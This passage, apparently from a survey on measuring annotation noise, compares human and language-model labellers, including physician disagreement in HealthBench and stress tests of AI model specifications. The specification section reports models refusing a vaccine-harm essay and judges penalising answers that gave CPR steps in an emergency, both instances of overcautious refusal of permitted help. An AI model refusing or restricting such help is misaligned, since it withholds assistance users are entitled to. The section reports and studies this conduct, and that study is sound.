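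The time between the two rounds also affects the result. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent as the gap grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. People may remember their answers after a short gap, while a long one gives them time to learn. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels that the same annotators gave to the same texts before and after a long labelling campaign, to study how their competence developed. A changed label in such a study may be an improvement.

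Changes in a reviewer's labels may not be independent of each other either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels from a list of seven. The two sequences of labels were similar but began one step apart, so one shift in interpretation could change many labels at once. Counting each change as a separate random flip would be a mistake. The study covers a single reader and unusual material, but reviewers who change their minds about a rule could produce the same effect.

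### Asking a model more than once

A model can label the same item dozens of times with no memory of its earlier answers. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) treats repeated runs of one prompt, typically 30, as separate raters and calculates Krippendorff's alpha across them.

To compare a model with a reviewer, an evaluator needs a flip rate for each. If *p*₁ is the reviewer's rate and *p*₂ the model's, the probability that exactly one of them flips is

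q = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

and the formula for *d* stays the same. A reviewer who contradicts herself on 10% of items has a flip rate of about 5.3%. A model whose runs contradict one another on 4% of items has a flip rate of about 2%. Together they give a *q* of 7.1%, and if one run of the model disagrees with one label from the reviewer on 22% of items, *d* is about 17%. The evaluator can also take the majority label of many runs and set *p*₂ close to zero, but then has to measure *D* again against those majority labels.

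Rerunning a model on the same text reveals only part of its inconsistency. Many evaluators use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word, so repeated runs should give the same answer. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a Llama model with this setting still changed about 12% of its verdicts when the researchers added informal filler words to the text, and a GPT model changed about 2%. A person would probably treat the altered text as the same item, so there is a good case for counting such changes as the model's occasion noise.

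*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how many verdicts in 100 changed, beyond what chance would produce, when an irrelevant feature changed. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five models from 2026. Altering the sentiment still changed 29 to 38 verdicts for the newer models. An evaluator who only reran the original prompt would miss both effects and might mistake a model's reaction to tone for a stable reading of the guideline.

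*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats items, prompt wordings and repeat runs as separate sources of variance, and uses a D-study to decide how many of each to include. Alternative wordings of a guideline must keep its meaning the same, which may be difficult if the original has no single definite meaning.

### Physicians and HealthBench

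In HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI, physicians read a conversation with a chatbot and decide whether its reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

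Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in the labels to the identity of the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, which leaves 81.8% unexplained by either. The physician's share is level noise, and it is small, so few of the disagreements arise because some physicians are generally stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise.

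That interpretation goes too far, because their statistical model has no term for the case. The remainder therefore also includes the ordinary variation between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't. A rough correction is possible from their published figures. If labels are scored 1 and 0 and two physicians differ on about 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement between physicians makes up about 60% of it, including the 2.4% for level noise. Real differences between cases then account for roughly 23 of the remainder's 81.8 percentage points.

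When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how individual physicians apply individual criteria, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half and the remainder did not change. So perhaps 8% of the variance comes from physicians who consistently read the same criterion differently, which could result from indeterminate wording or from differences in values.

No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can divide the rest of the disagreement into occasion noise and stable differences. If one physician marks a criterion as met and another marks it as not met, they may have firm opposing views because the criterion can be read two ways. Or both may lean towards "met", and the second may have decided otherwise that day. Both explanations would produce the same data. Asking ten physicians once each would not separate them either, because a split of six to four could come from two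 firm camps or from ten people who would each say "met" 60% of the time. Researchers can look for people who side with one another across many cases, but 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had only two graders.

A design with one observation for each combination of conditions cannot separate its highest-order interaction from pure error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, collected 14,400 scores but had this limitation because it had only one score per combination.

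Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists gave the same diagnosis on only 53% of second readings of breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer). Atypia is hard to diagnose, so the estimate is little more than a guess. A second round of grading would separate wavering views from firm ones, but it would not show whether the firm views came from the wording of the criterion, values or differences in medical knowledge.

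The study does contain some evidence about causes. A separate group of physicians had classified the uncertainty in the user's conversation for 8,526 cases. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases with only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no clear answer, and 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing. Compared with cases with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 1.01 times as high when the uncertainty was only irreducible and 2.55 times as high when it was reducible.

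This suggests that missing information causes more disagreement among physicians than medical ambiguity does. Physicians can be unsure of a diagnosis and still agree that a reply was suitably cautious. But the information was missing from the user's conversation, so the result is weak evidence about whether better-written criteria would help. Conversations that lack context may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the chatbot should have asked a question. The classification explained only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement.

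### Changing the task instead of the day

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students label 720 conversations, each with two possible chatbot replies, in two formats. In one format the students rated each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better reply and said how much better it was. Two students labelled each conversation, and each of them used both formats, at different times and in a different order.

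The students agreed about equally in both formats, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large differences more than small ones) of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. But they disagreed about mostly different conversations in each format. The correlation between the two sets of disagreements was only 0.2, and the most disputed conversations overlapped by about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. They also report that human and model disagreements overlapped even less, though they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

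If the format of the task affects which items are disputed, a platform could shift its disputes from some posts to others by changing the form that reviewers fill in. But occasion noise could explain much of the result. With two annotators per conversation, one careless label is enough to make an easy item look disputed, so the list of disputed items would have changed somewhat even if the students had done the same task twice. A student's choices matched across the two formats in 60% of cases, about as often as two different students agreed when comparing replies directly (59%). The instructions were also deliberately vague and did not define "quality", so each student could use a different standard on each occasion. A second round in the same format would have shown how much of the change came from the format.

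## Comparing human and model panels on the same items

Repeated labels can show that two judges firmly disagree about an item, but not why. One way to look for the reason is to have several people and several models label the same items independently and see which items divide each group. If a post divides both the reviewers and the models, the cause is probably the post or the guideline. If the reviewers all keep a post that the models all remove, the cause is more likely an unwritten practice or a competence gap. Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison on their 14 political science tasks.

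### Fourteen codebooks and thirteen models

Thirteen of the tasks come from articles published in leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. The other asks whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat. Nakamura and colleagues added it as a hard case because models were probably trained on little text about that concept. Each task asks a yes-or-no question about each of 100 randomly drawn texts, and the three coders and 13 models answered using the same codebook. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026.

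Two features of the design may have favoured the models. Few of the original articles came with full coding instructions, so Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed the codebooks from the articles with GPT-5.5's help and checked the results against the originals. GPT-5.5 then labelled texts under instructions it had helped to write. The human coders were also the study's authors, so they knew which pattern they had predicted.

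On the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. On the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. These models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks.

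### The texts that divided both groups

Similar scores could still come from disagreements about quite different texts. To check this, Nakamura and colleagues set aside each of the three coders in turn, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and measured how often each model matched the coder set aside. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched that coder on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they disagreed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

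With three coders and two labels, when two coders disagree, the third must agree with one of them and so is in the majority. The 66% is therefore the rate at which models gave the majority's label on split texts. Each split text also counts once as "clear", when the dissenter is the coder set aside, and this lowers the 89%. The more reliable tasks had 565 unanimous texts and 135 split ones. Excluding the cases where the dissenter was set aside gives a rough estimate that the models matched unanimous coders about 93% of the time.

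These figures allow a crude estimate of how many splits occurred because one coder slipped on an easy text. Models should side with the other two coders on about 93% of those texts. If they sided with the majority only half the time on the remaining split texts, slips would have to account for about 37% of all splits to produce the observed 66%. The less reliable tasks give nearly the same answer. The true share is probably lower, because models likely lean towards the majority on contested texts too. Most of the splits therefore need another explanation.

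Nakamura and colleagues also measured disagreement among the models using Gini impurity, which for two labels is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, the average was 0.075 where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. On the less reliable tasks, the corresponding averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

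With 13 models, a 12–1 vote gives an impurity of 0.14 and an 11–2 vote gives 0.26. The average on texts that divided people is therefore about what an 11–2 vote would produce, although some of those texts must have had closer votes and others unanimous ones. This is a clear rise, but it is far from an even division. If the codebook left a question open and each model settled it independently, close votes should be common. Instead, the models tended to lean the same way, and about a third of their labels on these texts went against the human majority. They may share a reading of the codebook or a mistake.

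Some individual models also changed their labels more often on disputed texts, meaning those that had split the coders. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on every text, at a setting that lets answers vary. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the disputed texts and 11% of the others. Two other models showed the same pattern, but the remaining four showed no clear difference, so a team with only one model cannot rely on repeated runs to find disputed texts. Changing the prompt worked better. When the researchers tried 64 versions of each prompt, the choice of version affected the labels of six of the seven models more on disputed texts.

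### Experts, crowd workers and other codebooks

The three coders were not specialists in all 14 subjects, and better-informed people might have agreed where they did not. Nakamura and colleagues therefore asked five political scientists with relevant doctorates to label 20 texts from one of two tasks. Half were the texts the models had agreed on most, and half were the ones they had agreed on least. The experts matched one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Two people guessing at random would match half the time. Subject knowledge doesn't seem to settle the texts on which the models disagreed, though the check covers only 20 texts in total.

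The study's 165 crowd workers, all in the United States, each labelled 20 texts chosen in the same way, with 10 to 13 workers per task. Their disagreement, measured by Gini impurity, rose from 0.24 on the texts where models disagreed least to 0.38 on those where models disagreed most. But the crowd workers agreed less with the three coders than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33. The models were closer to the coders on 11 of the 14 tasks.

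A noisy panel can also hide which texts are hard. On the two tasks that the experts labelled, crowd workers agreed with one another on 60% of the comparisons for easy texts and 66% for contested ones. An evaluator who used such a panel might conclude that the guideline was equally unclear throughout, when the real problem was that the workers were not following it.

Nakamura and colleagues repeated the analysis on three further studies whose researchers had written their own detailed instructions. The models again disagreed more on texts that divided the three coders. Two of these studies had published their original coders' individual labels, and the models also disagreed more where those coders had disagreed, although in one study the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). These results are a good answer to the concern that GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks, and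 a partial answer to the concern that the authors coded their own study.

### Hard texts with one right answer

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules is a shared source of disagreement. But the panels show only that some texts are harder than others for nearly everybody, and a hard text can still have only one correct label.

Suppose a platform has the rule "Remove posts that identify a child under 16", and a user congratulates a named girl on finishing Year 11 in England a year early. Pupils normally finish Year 11 at 15 or 16, so she must be 14 or 15, and the post breaks the rule. Reviewers who don't know the English school system will guess, and so will some models. The post would divide both panels, but redrafting the rule would not help, because the rule already settles the case.

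The contested texts that Nakamura and colleagues print seem to be of several kinds. In one, a speaker at the United Nations describes climate change as a threat to the survival of the Maldives, and coders have to decide whether a threat to a country's existence is a security threat. In another, a British minister thanks a colleague for her effective campaign, and coders have to decide whether routine parliamentary courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric. Better definitions could settle both. A third text, from the task on negative campaigning, is a fragment of conversation in which someone says "this is the best I can do". It lacks context that a reader would need and that no definition could supply.

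The researchers also tested whether six features of the texts predicted disagreement, including length, rare words, negation and pronouns with more than one possible referent. Only length had a significant effect, and only among people, who disagreed more about longer texts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to the rule, which fits the speech about the Maldives. Difficulty could explain the effect of length equally well, because a longer text gives a reader more to miss. When they tried a clearer codebook, agreement rose on one task, which is better evidence that the wording was at fault there.

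Tests with an answer key show how much models can disagree on questions that have a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of its multiple-choice questions, at least one model answered correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly and a majority vote of 15 models only 84.3%. Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain most of these failures. An evaluator who treated every split vote as a sign of unclear law would have flagged many questions that are clear to a competent Colombian lawyer.

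### Models that make the same mistakes

Conversely, a panel of models can agree on a wrong label. In the test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Language models often make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group of models and 60% in the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with similar architectures shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them, so a panel of the best available models may be less diverse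 than it looks.

Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are far more tempting than others, and independent test-takers would often choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question match. A pair counts as sharing unusually many errors only if its wrong answers match more often than that.

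The stricter baseline is useful for comparing models with one another, but tempting wrong answers also affect the comparison with people, because people can choose them as well. If half of the reviewers and half of the models choose the same wrong answer, the result looks exactly like disagreement over an ambiguous text.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar figures for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 must come from the events themselves, because two forecasters who both put the chance of an event at 50% will have identical errors whatever happens, even if they reasoned independently. The human range also comes from other research, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than the difference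 between these figures.

Nakamura and colleagues' main tasks had only two labels, so two models that mislabel the same text always give it the same wrong label. How often models mislabel the same texts therefore matters, but nobody can measure that without knowing the right labels. Still, it would be rash to treat 13 models as 13 independent opinions, and a 13-to-0 vote from them is weaker evidence that a text is clear than 13 independent votes would be.

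This affects the method that Nakamura and colleagues recommend for texts that stay ambiguous. They calculate a result twice, first with every ambiguous text labelled "no" and then with every one labelled "yes", and report the range. If 300 of 1,000 speeches are clearly about taxes, 550 are clearly not and 150 are ambiguous, the share about taxes lies between 30% and 45%. To avoid reading every text, the researcher uses disagreement among models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then corrects the estimate with a random sample that people have checked.

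The random sample should catch some ambiguous texts on which the models happened to agree. But the basic method assumes that the labels of unambiguous texts are correct, an assumption Nakamura and colleagues relax in an appendix. If the models share a misunderstanding and all label 60 speeches about customs duties as unrelated to taxes, the range will be in the wrong place, and checking only for ambiguity won't correct it. It is therefore sensible to choose texts for review because the models disagree on them, but not to skip texts just because the models agree.

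### Dividing a model's errors between the task and the model

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare people and models to try to estimate what percentage of a model's error comes from ambiguity in the task, which a better model could not remove, and what percentage comes from the model itself.

The study used four educational tasks and treated their published labels as correct. The tasks were sorting learning objectives into six levels, classifying a tutor's moves in a conversation, judging how far a teacher's reply builds on a pupil's remark, and rating the grammar of sentences by people learning English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 items per task. Two education graduate students, who had not produced the published labels, labelled 40 of those items from the same instructions.

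Let *h* be the share of items that the people got wrong and *m* the share that the model got wrong. Xu and colleagues then define

task-driven error = *m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*)

model-specific error = *m* − task-driven error

They calculate this separately for errors of one step on the scale, which they call boundary errors, and for errors of two or more steps, which they call conceptual errors.

GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all of the improvement was in model-specific error, while task-driven error changed by less than one percentage point. Better prompts also reduced mainly model-specific error. Xu and colleagues conclude that task-driven error limits how much better prompting can help, and that researchers can estimate this limit cheaply before they spend money on improvements.

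The formula uses only the two error rates and ignores which items the people and the model got wrong. Suppose each errs on 20% of items, and on exactly the same ones. The natural conclusion would be that all of the model's errors come from something in the items or instructions that affected everybody, but the formula attributes 10 points to the task and 10 to the model. It gives the same answer if the people and the model never erred on the same item, when there would be no sign of a shared cause. Whenever the two error rates are equal, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the model.

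The stability of task-driven error also comes largely from the arithmetic, as some invented error rates show.

| People's error rate | Model's error rate | Task-driven error | Model-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30% in the first two rows, task-driven error falls by half a point and model-specific error by 9.5 points. The formula would give the same split whichever errors the better model had corrected. So the finding that newer models and better prompts reduce only model-specific error would have appeared even if they had resolved exactly the items that people found ambiguous.

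An evaluator could use the same data to count the items that both people and the model got wrong. If each errs on 20% of items independently, both should be wrong on about 4%. An overlap well above that would point to a shared cause, which might be unclear wording, difficulty or a faulty published label. The study was too small to measure this precisely. Its main results use 20 items per task from each student, so a single label moves one student's error rate by five points. A better formula would not solve the problem of the published labels either, because two newcomers may differ from them by not knowing a practice that the original annotators shared.

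One result does not depend on the formula. Xu and colleagues asked the two students which tasks had blurred boundaries between neighbouring labels and which had labels that were hard to tell apart even when they were not neighbours. The students' rankings matched the kinds of error they had made. This suggests that people can give useful information about why they find a task hard, although the evidence comes from two people and four tasks.

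### Panels that judge model specifications

AI developers' specifications are harder to apply than most research codebooks because they contain many broad principles that can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in these specifications by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*). In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and the researchers used another model to score how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. They measured disagreement among the twelve models by the spread of these scores.

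They then tested the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole specification and labelled answers as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude labelled 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more judges after correcting for chance, was 0.42.

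Claude's greater strictness explains only some of this disagreement. Claude and o3 disagreed on about 32% of answers. Their flag rates imply that Claude alone flagged about 22% and o3 alone about 10%, so o3 was the stricter judge in about a third of their disagreements. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude judged that leaving out established theories broke the specification's requirement of factual accuracy, while o3 found no false statements in the answer and passed it. In another, o3 flagged an explanation of how banks assess loans because it had no disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude judged that none was needed because the example was educational. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the specification.

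They also claim that disagreement among the answering models strongly predicts faults in the specification. They treat it as a sign of a fault when at least two of the three judges flag the answers of all five OpenAI models. This happened in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed most. The rate rose with the degree of disagreement, from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest.

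The relationship is real, but it is a weak way to find faults. Even in the top group, more than 90% of scenarios showed no such sign. The rate also depends heavily on the rule for counting flags, rising from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. Five models failing together need not mean that the text is faulty, because one company trained all five, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. No people labelled the answers, so the study does not show whether a careful reader would have found the specification unclear in the same places.

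A specification can also have faults where the answering models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The specification asks models to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and Zhang and colleagues think this conflicts here with its emphasis on factual accuracy. A search limited to scenarios with high disagreement would have missed this case.

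*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against the published principles of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as judges. To compare the judges with people, it also had three paid annotators label 60 answers under OpenAI's specification. Cohen's kappa was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 between pairs of annotators, and ranged from −0.09 to 0.34 between an annotator and a model judge. Averaged over the judges, each annotator agreed with the models at least as well as with the other annotators.

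A model that agrees with these annotators as well as they agree with one another has met a very low standard, because two of the three pairs of annotators agreed about as often as chance would predict. Ahmed and colleagues point out that most answers were compliant, which lowers kappa, but they do not report raw agreement, so readers cannot tell how much of the low kappa this explains. The annotators may also have found the specification unclear or not read it carefully.

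The judges' average scores were fairly close. Most judges stayed within 0.05 of the panel's average, on a scale where 1 means every answer complied, though two judges could differ by more than 0.09 on the same model and specification. GPT-4.1 was the strictest judge and Gemini the most lenient. Because the scores are averages over many answers, two judges could have nearly equal scores and still flag different answers.

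Ahmed and colleagues blamed the specification in one case even though the judges agreed completely. A user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool, that nobody there knew CPR and that an ambulance was on its way, and asked for the steps. Three models gave them. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, models should help prevent it, but they should also avoid advice that could injure someone if improper and offer only generic suggestions with a disclaimer. All three judges marked the answers as non-compliant. They applied the wording faithfully, but the rule's purpose called for the opposite label. A search for badly drafted rules that covered only the cases where judges disagreed would have missed this one.

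## Reviewers' stated reasons and the rules inferred from their labels

Panels can identify the items that people and models dispute, but a split vote doesn't show whether the text is hard or the rule is unclear. Reviewers' stated reasons can help an evaluator tell which. Suppose two reviewers disagree about a post under the rule "Remove posts that praise violence". One removes it because "he calls the attacker a hero", and the other keeps it because "he is only quoting the attacker's brother". If the post never calls anybody a hero, the first reason is wrong. If both reasons fit the post, the reviewers disagree about whether the rule covers quoted praise.

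### Labels that their authors withdraw

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, turned this idea into a procedure for separating errors from defensible variation. Four annotators did natural language inference on 500 pairs of passage and statement, deciding whether the statement follows from the passage (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). All the pairs came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The annotators could give a pair several labels and explained each in one sentence. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all 1,933 explanations, shown without names and including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still approves their own explanation.

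In one passage, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the passage gives only the lowest price, and everyone accepted their reasons. Another chose "contradiction" because the price is in cents, not $5, but later rejected that reason. Two colleagues, half of the panel, accepted it, but "contradiction" counts as an error here because the verdict of the annotator who gave the reason decides.

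Of the 878 labels, 129 (15%) were errors in this sense. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that their writers no longer approved, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most colleagues approved. Some of this rise was inevitable, because deleting minority views makes the remaining labels more alike. The average number of labels per item is more informative. It fell only from 1.76 to 1.5 after the writers' withdrawals, so much of the variation did not come from errors.

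This procedure comes close to measuring reviewer error as defined earlier, but annotators saw their colleagues' explanations during the second look. An annotator may have found a colleague's argument more persuasive without having made a slip. Annotators also judged explanations rather than labels, and someone can reject a poorly worded explanation while still believing the label. Requiring every annotator who gave a label to abandon it before counting it as an error reduces this problem, but it makes a label given by four annotators harder to count as an error than a label given by one.

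That may partly explain why the four annotators' votes predicted the errors nearly as well as verdicts on their reasons did. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 when all the errors come first and was 14.7 for a random order. Ranking by how many of the four annotators had chosen a label scored 40.8, and ranking by fellow annotators' verdicts on the reasons scored 46.5. Ranking by votes from 100 crowd workers scored 32.5.

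### Strict judges and careless authors

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data with two definitions of error. When an error meant a departure from the consensus label, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This result is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns. When an error meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the odds were 0.68 times as high on ambiguous items. Annotators therefore departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items, but they also stood by their labels more often. If carelessness caused most of the disagreement, we would expect them to reject their labels more often on those items.

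Chew and colleagues also estimated that whether a judge accepted a reason depended about as much on the judge as on the item, and hardly at all on who had written the reason. On the scale of their statistical model, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.13 between writers.

The four annotators differed greatly in how often they withdrew their own labels. Judges found each annotator's reasons about equally convincing, so those who withdrew the most were probably stricter with themselves, not worse at labelling. An evaluator who counted withdrawals as mistakes would blame the most self-critical annotator. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

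Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasons more often than strictness and difficulty would predict. Chew and colleagues think this points to stable differences in interpretation, but they call it "evidence toward, not a proof". Two people might also accept each other's reasons because they use the same shortcut, learned from the same training examples, or follow the same unwritten practice.

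In HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, annotators gave reasons for their labels by marking the words that justified them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) measures the overlap between each pair of annotators by dividing the number of words both marked by the number either marked. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. The difference was not significant. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

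Skimming is therefore unlikely to explain most of these disagreements. The annotators may draw the line between offensive and hateful in different places. But two people can also highlight the same slur when one takes it as sincere and the other as a quotation, and someone who pressed the wrong key would still have highlighted sensible words. The highlights also don't show whether annotators draw the line differently because the guideline leaves it open or because they weigh the harm differently.

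People may disagree about reasons on the same items where they disagree about labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) contains two examples in which annotators rated how well highlighted words explained a hate-speech label. They gave similar ratings for a post with explicit slurs, but for an implicitly hostile post they disagreed about whether the words explained the label at all. Two examples are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the large differences between judges that Chew and colleagues found.

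### Reasons that models write

A reason is weak evidence for a label if its author could have defended any label equally well. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) repeated both rounds of the VariErr procedure with four open-weight models from 2024. They asked each model for reasons supporting every possible label, but allowed it to decline if there was no reasonable justification. Three models gave reasons for practically every label on every item, and the fourth gave reasons for an average of 2.87 of the three labels. The human annotators had justified 1.76 labels per item, but they had first chosen which labels to defend.

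The models then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each of their reasons supported the label it was given for. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when a model saw one reason at a time, and from 0.50 to 0.73 when it saw all its reasons for the item together. Discarding low-scoring reasons generally brought the models' labels closer to those of 100 crowd workers. An evaluator who asks a model to defend its label should therefore also ask it to defend the reviewer's label, and have the model or another judge compare the two defences.

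Weber-Genzel and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge the human annotators' reasons. Of the 100 labels it found most suspicious, 46 were errors, compared with 47 for the fellow annotators who judged the same reasons. GPT-4 was less reliable over the whole ranking, where it scored 31.3 and the fellow annotators scored 46.5, although newer models may do better.

### Justifications and causes

A stated reason may not be the real one. A reviewer who removes a post mainly because she has just removed ten others may sincerely explain that the poster sounded gleeful. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on people's inability to report accurately how they reach decisions, and research that questions whether a model's written step-by-step reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Similarly, when evaluators compare the policy clauses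 that two models cite for conflicting labels, those clauses may not be the real reasons for the labels.

A reason that a reviewer invents after choosing a label is still good evidence that the label is defensible, provided it fits the item and the guideline, but it may mislead an evaluator who wants to know why she chose that label. The VariErr procedure therefore works better for finding labels that nobody will defend than for explaining why annotators chose the others. Its annotators wrote their reasons while they labelled, which should make invented reasons less common but cannot exclude them.

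### Adding context or guidelines

Researchers can also look for the cause of a disagreement by supplying what might be missing and checking whether people then agree. Chen and Zhang (2023) tried this in two ways in *Judgment Sieve*. They first needed to distinguish raters who were unsure from raters who were confident but disagreed, so they had each rater mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one.

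Suppose Ana and Ben rate the toxicity of comments on a scale from 0 to 1. For one comment, Ana accepts any rating from 0.1 to 0.3 and Ben any rating from 0.6 to 0.8. For another, both accept any rating from 0.2 to 0.8. The *ambiguity* score is the average width of their ranges, which is 0.2 for the first comment and 0.6 for the second. The *disagreement* score is the width of one person's range (roughly the share of the other's range it would cover by chance) minus the share it actually covers. The first comment scores 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 because Ana and Ben firmly disagree, and the second scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 because they share the same uncertainty.

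Chen and Zhang had crowd workers rate the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. A new group of workers rated the same items with added context, such as the comment that a toxic comment replied to. Another group received new guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their disagreements in small groups. The experiment tested whether guidelines written after a discussion would help people who had not taken part in it.

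Context reduced ambiguity on the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth by 22.2% and 11.2%. A tenth is only five items per task, and items with extreme scores usually get less extreme ones when new people rate them, even if nothing else changes. But that would have lowered scores equally under both changes, and only the change that matched the problem (context for ambiguity, guidelines for disagreement) produced a significant reduction, so the effects are probably real but somewhat overstated.

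Across all 50 items, context reduced ambiguity but slightly raised average disagreement, though not significantly by the researchers' standard. Some raters who had been unsure may have become confident in different answers. The guidelines had no significant effect overall, and they made the most disputed word pairs more ambiguous, perhaps because they gave raters more to consider. In a simulation, Chen and Zhang gave each of the worst items only the change that matched its problem. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

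The wording of some new guidelines helps explain why they did not generalise. "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic" covers few comments. "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic" leaves the next rater to decide what is condescending. The guidelines worked better for word pairs than for toxicity, because raters can accept a convention such as "Antonyms are similar" without giving up anything they care about. Chen and Zhang suggest that disagreements about toxicity are harder to resolve.

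### How a discussion ends

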